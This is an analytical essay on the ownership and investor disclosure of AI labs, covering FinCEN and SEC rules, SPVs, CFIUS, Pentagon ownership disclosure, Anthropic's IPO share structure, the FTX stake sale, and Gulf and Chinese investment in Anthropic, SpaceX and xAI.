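Congress tried to create a central record of company owners with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which would have required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting companies formed in the United States. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information that Americans had already submitted (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting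 Requirements*, 2026). The final rule took effect on 14 August, when it appeared in the Federal Register (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies*).

Only certain entities formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still have to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, so the Delaware SPV is exempt. The Cayman vehicle would not normally need to register in a state just to invest in the SPV, so it probably doesn't report either. Even if it had to report, McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* says that a foreign pooled fund has to name at most one person, a non-American with substantial control over it, which would exclude a passive investor.

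The exemption made no difference to the investor in this example, because the original law would have required the Delaware SPV to report its manager, but not someone with an indirect interest of 12%. Some SPVs would have been exempt anyway because of who managed them. The government lost more information about simpler arrangements. For example, a foreign investor who set up a Delaware LLC to buy lab shares and owned all of it would have had to be reported to FinCEN, but no longer has to be.

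FinCEN also delayed a rule that would cover fund managers themselves, moving its effective date from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2028. The rule would require registered investment advisers, and many of those exempt from registration, to run programs against money laundering and report suspicious activity. FinCEN will reconsider how much the rule should cover, according to its *Treasury Announces Postponement and Reopening of Investment Adviser Rule*. It plans to coordinate that review with a related rule on how advisers identify their customers, according to Proskauer's *FinCEN Finalizes Two-Year Delay of the Investment Adviser AML Rule* (2026).

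Many managers check their investors anyway, because banks, administrators or foreign laws require it, and because dealing with a sanctioned person is illegal whether or not a manager has a formal program. But until 2028 at the earliest, SPV managers will generally have no duty under this rule to report investors they have doubts about. Even after that, the government would receive reports only about activity that managers found suspicious, not a list of everyone who invests in AI labs.

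The Internal Revenue Service, which is also part of the Treasury, routinely receives some names. If the Delaware SPV is taxed as a partnership, it must report each partner's share of its income, and the Cayman vehicle is a partner. If the Cayman vehicle is a corporation, its tax form can identify it as the owner without naming its investors. Officials elsewhere in government would also struggle to use this information, because federal law tightly restricts who can see tax returns.

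### When one shareholder is really a hundred people

Congress wrote section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, the source of today's 2,000-holder threshold, to make companies report publicly rather than to identify the final buyers of their shares. The threshold applies to companies that end their fiscal year with more than $10 million in assets, according to Cooley GO's *What is the 500 stockholder rule?*

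Under the SEC rule *Definition of securities "held of record"* (eCFR), a partnership or company in the ledger usually counts as one holder, no matter how many people invest through it.

Suppose a lab has 300 ordinary investors in its ledger, 40 SPVs with 100 investors each, and 3,000 employees who aren't counted because they received their shares as pay. More than 7,000 people have a stake in the lab, but it counts only 340 holders. If the SPVs instead sign forward contracts with existing shareholders, they don't appear in the ledger, and the count falls to 300.

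The exception for entities used mainly to get around the threshold applies even if the company only has reason to know of that purpose. If it covered all 40 SPVs, the lab would have 4,300 holders and would have to register. But it is hard to show that avoiding the threshold is an SPV's main purpose, because its manager can nearly always point to another one, such as letting small investors pool their money or giving the company one person to negotiate with.

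Goldman Sachs drew attention to this problem in January 2011, when it planned a vehicle through which its clients could buy up to $1.5 billion of Facebook shares. After heavy press coverage and controversy over an American disclosure rule, Goldman excluded its American clients and sold $1 billion to clients abroad.

In the JOBS Act the following year, Congress raised the general threshold from 500 holders to 2,000 and told the SEC to study the exception. FindKnowDo's *SEC Special JOBS Act Report on Issuer Registration under Section 12(g)* describes how SEC staff reviewed the rule's history and past enforcement and concluded that the agency already had adequate powers.

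In *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Anat Alon-Beck argues that SPVs helped companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money on the scale of a public company without publishing accounts as a public company does. Alon-Beck writes that "Silicon Valley spent years using opacity as a growth strategy" and turned against SPVs only when companies began preparing to go public.

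Broader data give this argument some support. *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them* (Alon-Beck and Livingstone, 2023) examined SEC filings by companies that reached valuations of $1 billion while private and then went public. It found that their average number of record holders doubled in the decade after the JOBS Act. The average company in the study would have broken the old limit, and many had substantially more beneficial owners than record holders. But there is no public evidence that either OpenAI or Anthropic would have had to register if it had counted everyone behind its SPVs. Anthropic was also turning SPVs away by the summer of 2025, more than a year before it listed.

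The SEC could try to require companies to count beneficial owners in every case. Allison Herren Lee, then a commissioner, suggested in 2021 that the agency reconsider its counting method. Opponents could argue that Congress rejected the idea. *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* notes that the JOBS Act did not explicitly authorize the SEC to do this, and cites a warning that such a rule would in effect reverse the act.

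A company would also struggle to do this kind of count, because it would have to ask every fund how many investors it has, and some of those investors are funds too. It would not need all the investors' names, though. If the lab had to register, it would publish its accounts and the names of its largest holders, but not the name of the foreign investor with 0.12%.

### Defense contracts and investment screening

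A lab that works for the Pentagon may eventually have to look further into its own ownership. Section 847 of the defense act that Congress passed in December 2019 requires many contractors to disclose their beneficial owners and any foreign ownership, control or influence. Previously, only contractors cleared for classified work had to do this, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Those contractors have had to report on a form whether foreigners own 5% or more of any class of their shares, and whether 10% or more of their voting shares are held in names that conceal the beneficial owner.

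The wider requirement does not apply yet. On 7 May 2026, the Pentagon proposed a rule to implement it and accepted comments until 6 July, according to the Federal Register (2026). It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

Under the proposal, a company that bids for a contract worth more than $5 million would have to give the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) contact details for each beneficial owner and keep them current during the contract. Officials could not award the contract unless the agency's system listed the company as eligible. If they found a risk that could be reduced, the company would have 90 days to carry out a plan to reduce it.

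Even then, the rule might not apply to AI labs. It would exempt contracts for commercial products and services unless a senior official decided that a particular contract posed a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The Pentagon had not yet chosen that official when it published the proposal. Labs often sell the government much the same models they sell to businesses, so those sales could count as commercial. OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon agreement of 2025 was a prototype "other transaction", a type of deal that mostly falls outside the procurement regulations the rule would amend.

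The definition of a beneficial owner could also limit what officials learn. Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures* explains that the definition is meant to cover the people or entities ultimately behind a contractor. But the act sets the SEC's definition as a minimum, and that definition depends on who has the power to vote or sell shares. The foreign investor in the example has neither power. In June 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would change the definition and lower the contract threshold to $500,000, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms* (2026). The lower threshold would cover more contractors, but on its own it would not reveal smaller investors.

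The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency group that the Treasury chairs, can question the parties to a deal that nobody reported to it. But it first has to learn of the deal from a tip, a news report, another agency or its own research. A forward contract between a venture fund and a Delaware SPV leaves little evidence for CFIUS to find, because there is no announcement or ledger entry.

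### What a listing adds

A company that goes public has to list in its prospectus everyone who beneficially owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, along with the holdings of its directors and senior executives. Outsiders could learn more about who owns Anthropic from its prospectus than from years of press reports about private sales of its shares.

Anthropic also disclosed its main nonvoting shareholders. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock after the IPO and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), published two days before trading began, listed 14.7% and 13.7%. The percentages probably fell because Anthropic enlarged the offering from the 825 million shares planned in its *S-1/A-3* to 980 million.

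Amazon had converted only some of the notes it received for its early investments, and Technopolis News reports that converting the rest would have raised its stake to 23.8%. Anthropic also named the seven companies that bought $26 billion of nonvoting shares in a private sale alongside the IPO: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, which belongs to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

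The contracts Anthropic filed contained details that an ownership table could miss. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes shares that belong to two charities, and that Amazon's stake was capped at 12%. Amazon ended up with more than 12%, so the parties presumably measured the cap differently or changed it before the IPO.

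After a company lists, the duty to report passes to the investors. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of its voting shares generally has to file Schedule 13D within five business days. The filer must give its citizenship or place of incorporation, the source of its money and its plans for the company. Investors who don't seek control can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G instead, often with a later deadline. The rules exempt nonvoting shares, so Amazon and Google can probably add to their nonvoting holdings without filing either schedule.

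For a company as large as Anthropic, 5% is a very high threshold. Amazon's and Google's shares make up 28% of its stock, which leaves at most about 9.6 billion voting Class A shares. On 20 November, 5% of those would have cost up to about $43 billion, so an investor could own $20 billion of Anthropic stock without filing either schedule. A professional fund manager with at least $100 million in American listed stocks has to report its holdings every quarter on Form 13F, but it doesn't have to name its clients. The first of these reports to include Anthropic should arrive by mid-February 2027.

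Schedules 13D and 13G also focus more on who controls the shares than on who profits from them. Suppose a fund owns 6% of a listed lab, and one foreign investor supplied 60% of the fund's money but has no say over its decisions. The fund and its manager have to file, and they must identify anyone they know is entitled to the dividends or sale proceeds from more than 5% of the class. The foreign investor's portion is only 3.6%, so they can leave its name out of the filing.

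Most small holders are also missing from the company's ledger, because their brokers hold the shares for them in what the SEC (2004) calls "street name". If the foreign investor bought 12,000 of the lab's shares through a bank in Singapore after the listing, the bank might hold them through an American custodian, which would hold them through a securities depository. The lab's ledger would list the depository's nominee, and the custodian might know only that its customer was a bank.

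Street-name ownership also affects the count of record holders. According to PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?*, companies count each account at the depository separately, but treat shares a broker holds for its customers as belonging to the broker. The SEC first proposed counting the customers but dropped the idea.

A listed company can ask brokers for their customers' names, but any customer can keep their name from the company by objecting to disclosure. The SEC can demand more from an American broker, but it would probably need help from Singapore's authorities to find out who the bank's customer was. The company can't solve the problem by banning street-name ownership. Some companies tried, but a rule the SEC adopted in 2004 bars transfer agents, the firms that maintain shareholder ledgers, from handling transfers of publicly registered shares that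 carry such a ban.

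## Do these controls keep hostile or state-linked owners out?

In the earlier example, a foreign investor paid $600,000 through a Singapore feeder fund for an interest in 0.12% of the lab that almost nobody could trace. If that investor secretly works for a hostile government, the government will make money when the lab does well, but it won't have a vote, a right to see the lab's accounts or a contract with anyone who works there. Owners who get more than money usually hold shares directly, and the company has usually approved them.

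### What a small stake gives its owner

The rules for CFIUS, the interagency group that screens foreign investment, contain a useful test. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. If a stake falls short of control, the committee can generally review it only if the business has sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data and the investor also gets at least one of these:

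- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, or the right to attend as an observer or nominate a member
- a part in decisions about the sensitive technology or data, other than by voting shares

Someone with a few shares has little voting power. In a lab with 10 million shares, 1,000 shares carry one ten-thousandth of the votes. An investor in a special purpose vehicle (SPV) has no vote, because the SPV's manager votes the shares.

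| Owner | Votes | Information from the lab | Other leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investor in an SPV, or token holder | None | Only what the manager or issuer passes on | None over the lab |
| Buyer of an employee's forward contract | None, unless the employee agrees to vote as the buyer wishes | None officially | A hold over the employee |
| SPV manager | The SPV's shares | Whatever the lab sends stockholders | Possible friendships with executives |
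| Large fund that invests directly | Its own shares | Often regular accounts, sometimes board papers | Can offer or refuse more money |
| Major supplier that also owns shares | Depends on the class of share | Whatever its contracts require | Controls chips, computing power or loans |

A large fund that invests directly usually signs an investors' rights agreement. Under typical terms, investors with stakes above a certain size receive quarterly accounts and a budget and can question executives, although the company can withhold trade secrets. A foreign government with access to this information might learn which suppliers the lab depends on and when it will next need money, but it would not learn how to train a model.

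Investors in funding rounds also have some influence that secondary buyers lack. A fund that supplied a tenth of the last round can hint that it may skip the next one. A secondary buyer pays the previous holder, so the lab loses no funding if that buyer becomes unhappy.

A small contract with an employee who has sensitive information could be more useful to an intelligence service than a much larger stake. Suppose an engineer has secretly sold 1,000 shares forward for $40,000, in breach of the lab's rules, and the shares are now worth $150,000. The buyer could get the engineer fired by revealing the sale, and is owed more than the engineer may be able to raise. A hostile buyer could ask for information in place of the debt.

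No case of this at an AI lab is publicly known, and intelligence services have many other ways to approach an employee. But a strict resale ban may increase the danger if it pushes staff who need cash into contracts they have to hide. Regular tender offers make staff less tempted to sign such contracts.

### Who bought FTX's Anthropic shares

When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic stake in 2024, it was hard for it to be selective about buyers because it needed the best price for its creditors. A bankruptcy court can often let a buyer take property free of other people's claims, but Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract between an FTX affiliate and the first group of buyers, left Anthropic's transfer restrictions in place.

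Each buyer had to complete a questionnaire, state that it was investing for its own account, and accept Anthropic's voting, first-refusal and investors' rights agreements. The transfer papers included Anthropic's consent, so Anthropic had a way to reject buyers even though a court was supervising the sale.

Anthropic ruled out Saudi money because of national security concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which relays a CNBC report. Anthropic's founders could reject buyers but did not help find them.

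The largest buyer turned out to be another Gulf state's fund. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund that belongs to Abu Dhabi, agreed to pay $500 million. The contract lists 24 buyers, all at $30.0045 a share:

| Buyer | Shares | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mubadala | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million |
| Jane Street, an American trading firm | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million |
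| Two vehicles run by Forge | 1,026,013 | $30.8 million |
| Two vehicles run by Hiive | 483,226 | $14.5 million |
| 17 others | 6,459,877 | $193.8 million |
| Total | 29,465,891 | $884.1 million |

The other buyers included the Ford Foundation, which spent $5 million, and a private individual who spent $20 million. FTX sold the rest of its stake for $452.2 million, according to a 31 May court filing cited in BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale*. The venture fund G Squared paid $135 million of that, and more than 20 other buyers paid the rest. The two sales came to about $1.34 billion. The $800 million in the headline is probably FTX's approximate profit, since it had paid $500 million for the stake.

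Mubadala, a UAE firm, bought about 37% of the Anthropic shares FTX sold, or roughly 3% of Anthropic if FTX owned 8%. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* wrongly describes a UAE firm as having bought the whole 8% stake. Mubadala, Jane Street, Fidelity and G Squared together supplied 58% of the money, so OnlyCFO is wrong that SPVs bought most of the stake, although pooled vehicles may have made up most of the buyers.

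Five of the 24 buyers in the first sale had "Anthropic" in their names, which suggests that their managers set them up for this one investment. Anthropic accepted Forge's and Hiive's vehicles in 2024, and both companies were among the eight it publicly named in May 2026. Their earlier purchases explain why some customers believed an SPV could be legitimate, though they do not show that the later offers were valid.

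The ban on Saudi money also had a gap. Anthropic could check the names in the contract, but according to OnlyCFO, many of the vehicles later sold interests to other people, whose names Anthropic could not check. A Saudi investor could have bought one of these interests without Anthropic knowing, though there is no evidence that any did.

### How Gulf state funds became acceptable

Anthropic dropped its objection to some Gulf money in July 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei admitted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, which cites an internal message obtained by WIRED. He wrote that refusing to let any bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle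 to run a business on".

Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. TechRepublic reports that he later defended Gulf investments by saying they would be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money.

Two months later, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, as a "significant" investor in its $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The round valued the company at $183 billion, so Qatar bought less than the roughly 7% sold to all investors. The following month, OpenAI let Abu Dhabi's MGX buy employees' shares. Mubadala was a founding partner of MGX, so Abu Dhabi's state investors had by then bought into both labs.

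A state fund is not necessarily hostile. The UAE and Qatar are American security partners, and a company can keep an investment fairly passive by refusing the investor a board seat and limiting what information it sees. But these stakes show that a consent rule keeps out only the owners a board chooses to reject. Anthropic changed its judgment about Gulf money when it needed much more capital, although the governments concerned had not become democratic.

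### Chinese money in SpaceX and xAI

The best evidence about Chinese money in a tightly controlled company comes from SpaceX, because a Delaware lawsuit forced its chief financial officer and a major middleman to testify. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so people who had invested in SpaceX through funds gained an interest in an AI lab.

In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that three Chinese-backed asset managers had sold more than $30 million of shares in SpaceX, xAI and Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. The managers used SPVs that hid the investors' identities from the public, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Herald. The sales took place over two years, and the investors mainly wanted profit rather than technology or political influence, according to The Standard's *Chinese investors privately pour millions into Elon Musk*. The Financial Times's sources were people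 involved in the deals, who had an interest in making them sound harmless. The summaries don't break down the $30 million by company, so xAI's part could have been very small.

Later that month, ProPublica published testimony from Iqbaljit Kahlon, whose firm, Tomales Bay Capital, bought SpaceX shares and sold interests in them to wealthy investors. Kahlon said SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors because it was a defense contractor, but found them "acceptable" if they came through offshore vehicles. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, testified that the company had no formal policy, only "preferences that kind of feel like a policy". He said he asked fund managers to avoid Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners.

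In the public part of his testimony, nobody asked Johnsen whether an offshore vehicle made Chinese money acceptable. ProPublica put Kahlon's account to 13 lawyers and other experts. Twelve had never heard of an American company with such a requirement and could think of no purpose for it except concealment. The thirteenth had heard of companies doing it to hide foreign investment. Some also offered a more innocent explanation, that SpaceX might have wanted to keep legal investments from drawing attention in the press and Congress.

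In 2021 Kahlon was raising money to buy more than $500 million of SpaceX shares from a Florida private equity firm, and a Shanghai company called Leo Group sent him $50 million. Leo then mentioned SpaceX in a regulatory filing, and the Chinese business press reported it. SpaceX used its power over sales to have Leo's purchase canceled, buy much of the Florida firm's stake itself and let Kahlon buy a smaller part.

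Johnsen testified that the coverage gave SpaceX's competitors a story to use against it. Kahlon said he had planned to tell Johnsen about Leo and expected him to agree. SpaceX could stop a foreign buyer when it wanted to, but it acted only after the deal became public, and it kept letting Kahlon's firm buy large amounts of stock. Embarrassment therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as Chinese ownership.

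ProPublica reported in October 2025 that Kahlon had also testified that Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table". If so, SpaceX itself had accepted them as shareholders. Kahlon did not name them or say how much they owned. Musk Watch reports that Ping An, a Chinese financial group it describes as government-linked, disclosed an investment in SpaceX. Neither SpaceX nor Ping An's venture arm answered Musk Watch's questions.

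In June 2026 ProPublica obtained Tomales Bay's investor list, which included at least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. Each had invested between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021. Even at SpaceX's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, $40 million would have bought only about 0.12% of the company. All the investors ProPublica identified appeared to be wealthy businesspeople or their children.

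The information that might have come with these stakes is more worrying than their size. Kahlon had told Leo it would get quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and chances to interview Johnsen. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a professor who has screened foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that details of contracts or suppliers could be useful to Chinese intelligence.

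Tomales Bay's lawyer said its investors received only the fund's accounts, including quarterly valuations, and no sensitive information about SpaceX. That could be true despite Kahlon's promises, since SpaceX canceled Leo's deal. SpaceX did not respond to ProPublica's questions for any of the three articles.

The list also shows that an investor's nationality may reveal little. An entity belonging to David Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture firm MPCi, invested $15 million in 2020. MPCi had backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors, including two satellite companies that the US government sanctioned. MPCi said Su was a Singapore citizen and resident who had received no nonpublic information about SpaceX. Tomales Bay's lawyer said that some investors with Chinese or Russian mailing addresses were citizens and residents of the United States or other friendly countries. Su might have been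 allowed to invest under a ban on Chinese citizens, despite his firm's stakes in SpaceX's competitors, while a ban based on addresses might have excluded harmless Americans.

ProPublica could not identify the investors behind some names on the list. For example, a Delaware company called HAL9001 Partners Fund I invested about $10 million, and the venture capitalist who signed its incorporation papers did not tell ProPublica whose money it was.

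### What Anthropic's share classes protect

A company that can't identify its owners can still limit what they control. Anthropic's share classes give 50.1% of the general vote to the founders' Class F share and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board.

Anthropic has seven directors. According to Zinner, the trust elects four and the general vote elects three, whom the founders can choose by themselves. If a hostile government had secretly bought 10% of the Class A shares on 20 November, it would have paid up to about $85 billion. All the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, so the government would have just under 5%. It would have no say over the trust's four seats and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes.

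This protects the company against a takeover through the stock market about as well as any voting structure could, but it also concentrates power in very few people. The founders' company has seven members and votes as the majority decides, so any four of them control the Class F share, as Wise points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). The trust has five positions, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. An adversary who wanted influence would do better to pressure, deceive or befriend these people than to buy shares.

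Amazon's and Google's large holdings carry no general votes, but the shares generally gain them if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its nearly two billion shares to one such buyer, that buyer would have about 17% of the Class A votes and roughly 8% of the general vote, and the founders could still outvote that buyer.

Suppliers' contracts may give them more influence over Anthropic than their shares do. Google has promised the company another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and AMD's financing depends partly on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to finance some of the payments for it, and now owns Anthropic stock. Zinner points out that such contracts include rights over when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. This doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.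 But about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due within a year of September 2026, so a dispute with a major supplier could hurt it much more than an angry shareholder could.

Shareholders also have some legal rights that voting rules don't remove. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' interests against those of other people and its stated mission. Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock can sue to enforce that duty. At the price on 20 November, $2 million of stock was fewer than 23,000 shares. A hostile owner could sue to waste executives' time or seek internal documents, although a judge could dismiss a weak case and restrict access to confidential papers.

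These defenses were not all in place while Anthropic's shares were trading privately. The founders' Class F share dates only from the IPO, and the trust had held its right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. OpenAI's shareholders do not choose its board either. When the company restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors.

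### Boards compared with governments

A board can act much faster than a government and needs less evidence. CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal and usually up to 45 more to investigate it. The president then has 15 days to decide, and can block the deal only on credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security. Anthropic could rule out Saudi buyers without proving anything about them, and SpaceX could cancel Leo's purchase without showing that Leo meant harm.

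A board also sees a direct buyer's name before the sale, whereas CFIUS may never hear of a small deal. According to ProPublica, CFIUS's authority typically doesn't extend to small, purely passive investments, and companies have to report Chinese investments only in limited circumstances. If government officials learn of a deal, however, they can question everyone in the chain and block or reverse the transaction, while a board's consent rule may bind only the company's own shareholders.

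The main weakness of relying on boards is that companies rarely restrict sales for national security reasons. According to OnlyCFO, they usually do it to have fewer shareholders to manage, keep out competitors and fraudsters, and stay below the threshold for public reporting. They also want to keep down the official valuation used to set the price of employees' options, which frequent sales at high prices could push up. Sometimes the company or its investors want to buy the shares cheaply themselves.

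A company can meet several of these goals just by keeping its own shareholder register in order. If it wants few record holders, it can accept one SPV with 100 unknown investors behind it. OnlyCFO thinks Anthropic had no real incentive to spend money pursuing hidden sales as long as it could call them void. A government trying to find a hostile investor would want to know who the investors behind the SPV are.

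Boards may also delegate the checking to people who profit from finding buyers. Johnsen said he trusted Kahlon to bring in only investors SpaceX approved of, while Kahlon's firm earned fees from those investors. Because boards make these decisions privately, outsiders usually can't tell whether a board rejected a buyer for security reasons, to punish an employee or to get a better price for itself.

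Once a lab goes public, its board loses most of its power to choose shareholders. SpaceX barred investors in mainland China and Hong Kong from its IPO because of "regulatory and compliance risks", according to a Bloomberg report that ProPublica cites, but the ban did not cover later trades on the exchange. A listed lab's protection depends mainly on its voting structure, its control of confidential information and the government's screening powers.

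### Compulsory disclosure and its costs

Some critics want the government to find out who the owners are instead of leaving it to companies. Warren and Kim (2026), two Democratic senators, wrote to the defense secretary on 5 February to ask how many SpaceX shares belonged to investors with ties to China or other adversaries. They asked for a full list of those investors and whether any of them could see nonpublic information. They also urged the Pentagon to review foreign influence over SpaceX and to consider with the Treasury whether CFIUS should examine the investments.

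The senators cited SpaceX's acquisition of xAI as a further reason for concern. They acknowledged that no public information showed what percentage of SpaceX Chinese investors owned or whether those investors influenced how it was run. The Pentagon's definition of foreign influence, quoted in their letter, requires the power to direct or decide matters affecting a company's management or operations. A dozen unconnected investors with tiny passive stakes would probably not meet it. Experts told ProPublica that officials regularly ask companies to add Chinese investors' stakes together, which makes more sense if the investors might act for the same government.

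Congress could go further and require every large AI lab to report its final owners, including people who invest through funds. This would help officials spot when the same person or government is behind several small stakes. It would also cost each SPV much the same amount whatever its size. Suppose checking and reporting an SPV's investors costs $20,000. If 100 people each put in $5,000, that is 4% of their money, or $200 each. For a single investor who put in $25 million, it would be less than 0.1%.

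Penalizing labs for missing or false information about their owners could also hurt employees. Labs might approve fewer sales, and the remaining buyers could demand a lower price. If a lab stopped holding tender offers, staff who needed money might turn to the secret contracts that expose them to blackmail.

A public register would also help thieves and foreign intelligence services choose targets, because it would name people who own valuable lab shares. Officials could keep the register confidential, but they would then have to protect it. The Treasury's decision in August 2026 to end ownership reporting for American companies suggests that the current administration would resist a new register.

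A narrower rule could require labs and fund managers to report anyone who controls a block of shares, receives confidential information about the lab or has a right to influence its decisions, however small the stake. It would cover an SPV's manager but not its ordinary investors. Labs could adopt much of this by contract without waiting for Congress, and the contracts could also bar managers from passing on confidential information.

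This would have covered the access that Kahlon offered Leo, whether or not Leo's money came through the Cayman Islands. It would depend on managers telling the truth, and it would do little about an employee's secret forward contract, which neither side would want to report.
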